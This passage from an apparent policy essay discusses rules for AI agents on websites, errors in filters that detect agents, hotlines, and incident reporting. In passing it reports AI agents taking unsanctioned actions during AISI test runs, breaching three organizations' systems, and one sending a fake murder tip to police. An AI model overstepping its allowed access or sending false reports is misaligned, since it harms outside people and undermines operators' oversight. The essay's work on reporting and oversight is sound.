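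No-go rules could also shut out agents that people have good reason to use. A blind person might rely on one to complete a badly designed form, and a shop could ban agents mainly to stop customers from comparing prices. Rules that treat reading a site differently from submitting something to it would avoid some of this harm. A public office could also accept agent submissions that a named person had reviewed.

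A site that tries to detect undeclared agents will make mistakes. Suppose a tip line receives 1,000 tips, 100 of them written by agents, and its filter catches 90 percent of the agents' tips but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It holds back 90 tips from agents and 45 from people, so a third of the flagged tips come from possible witnesses. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever people greatly outnumber agents. Philadelphia's filter happened to catch a false tip, but the number of true tips it also catches is unknown. A department that relies on such a filter should have someone look through the spam.

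### Hotlines and incident reports

An operator can stop an agent quickly if people can reach the operator. AISI ended all its runs within about an hour of the first security alert. But that alert came on July 28, three days after the unsanctioned actions began. AISI might have stopped them sooner if a maintainer had known where to report a suspicious account.

For an agent that somebody runs at home, the company supplying the model might be a better contact than the owner, because it can cut off access. This doesn't work for models that anyone can download and run, such as Kimi K2.5, which four of the six agents in Shapira and colleagues' study used. A hotline would also attract false complaints, such as from a business that wanted to disable a rival's agent. If a complaint were false, pausing the agent's access to one site while somebody checked would do less damage than shutting the agent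 down everywhere.

Of these lessons, incident reporting has been put into practice the most. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House began requiring companies to disclose such incidents after Anthropic's disclosures. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the three organizations whose systems Claude entered, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), has an AI-written summary and a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The monitor is useful for finding cases, but it can't include incidents that nobody disclosed.

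Anthropic also published a transcript from one of its cybersecurity incidents so that others could build on its analysis, and AISI planned an independent review by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. San Francisco wanted similar outside review of Waymo's stops during the blackout.

None of this guarantees that the affected person hears about the incident. A disclosure rule could require an operator to notify that person within a few days of finding the problem, before any public report. In Philadelphia, this would have shortened only the last nine days of the delay. The first 72 days passed before Anthropic found the tip, so operators would also need a duty to check what their agents send to strangers. Publication could wait until the affected organization had fixed any weakness in its systems.

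Operators will still leave things out of their reports, whether by oversight or by choice, so outsiders need somewhere to file their own. A maintainer who suspects that an agent is running a strange account has no equivalent of the 311 line that San Franciscans could call about a stalled robotaxi during the blackout.
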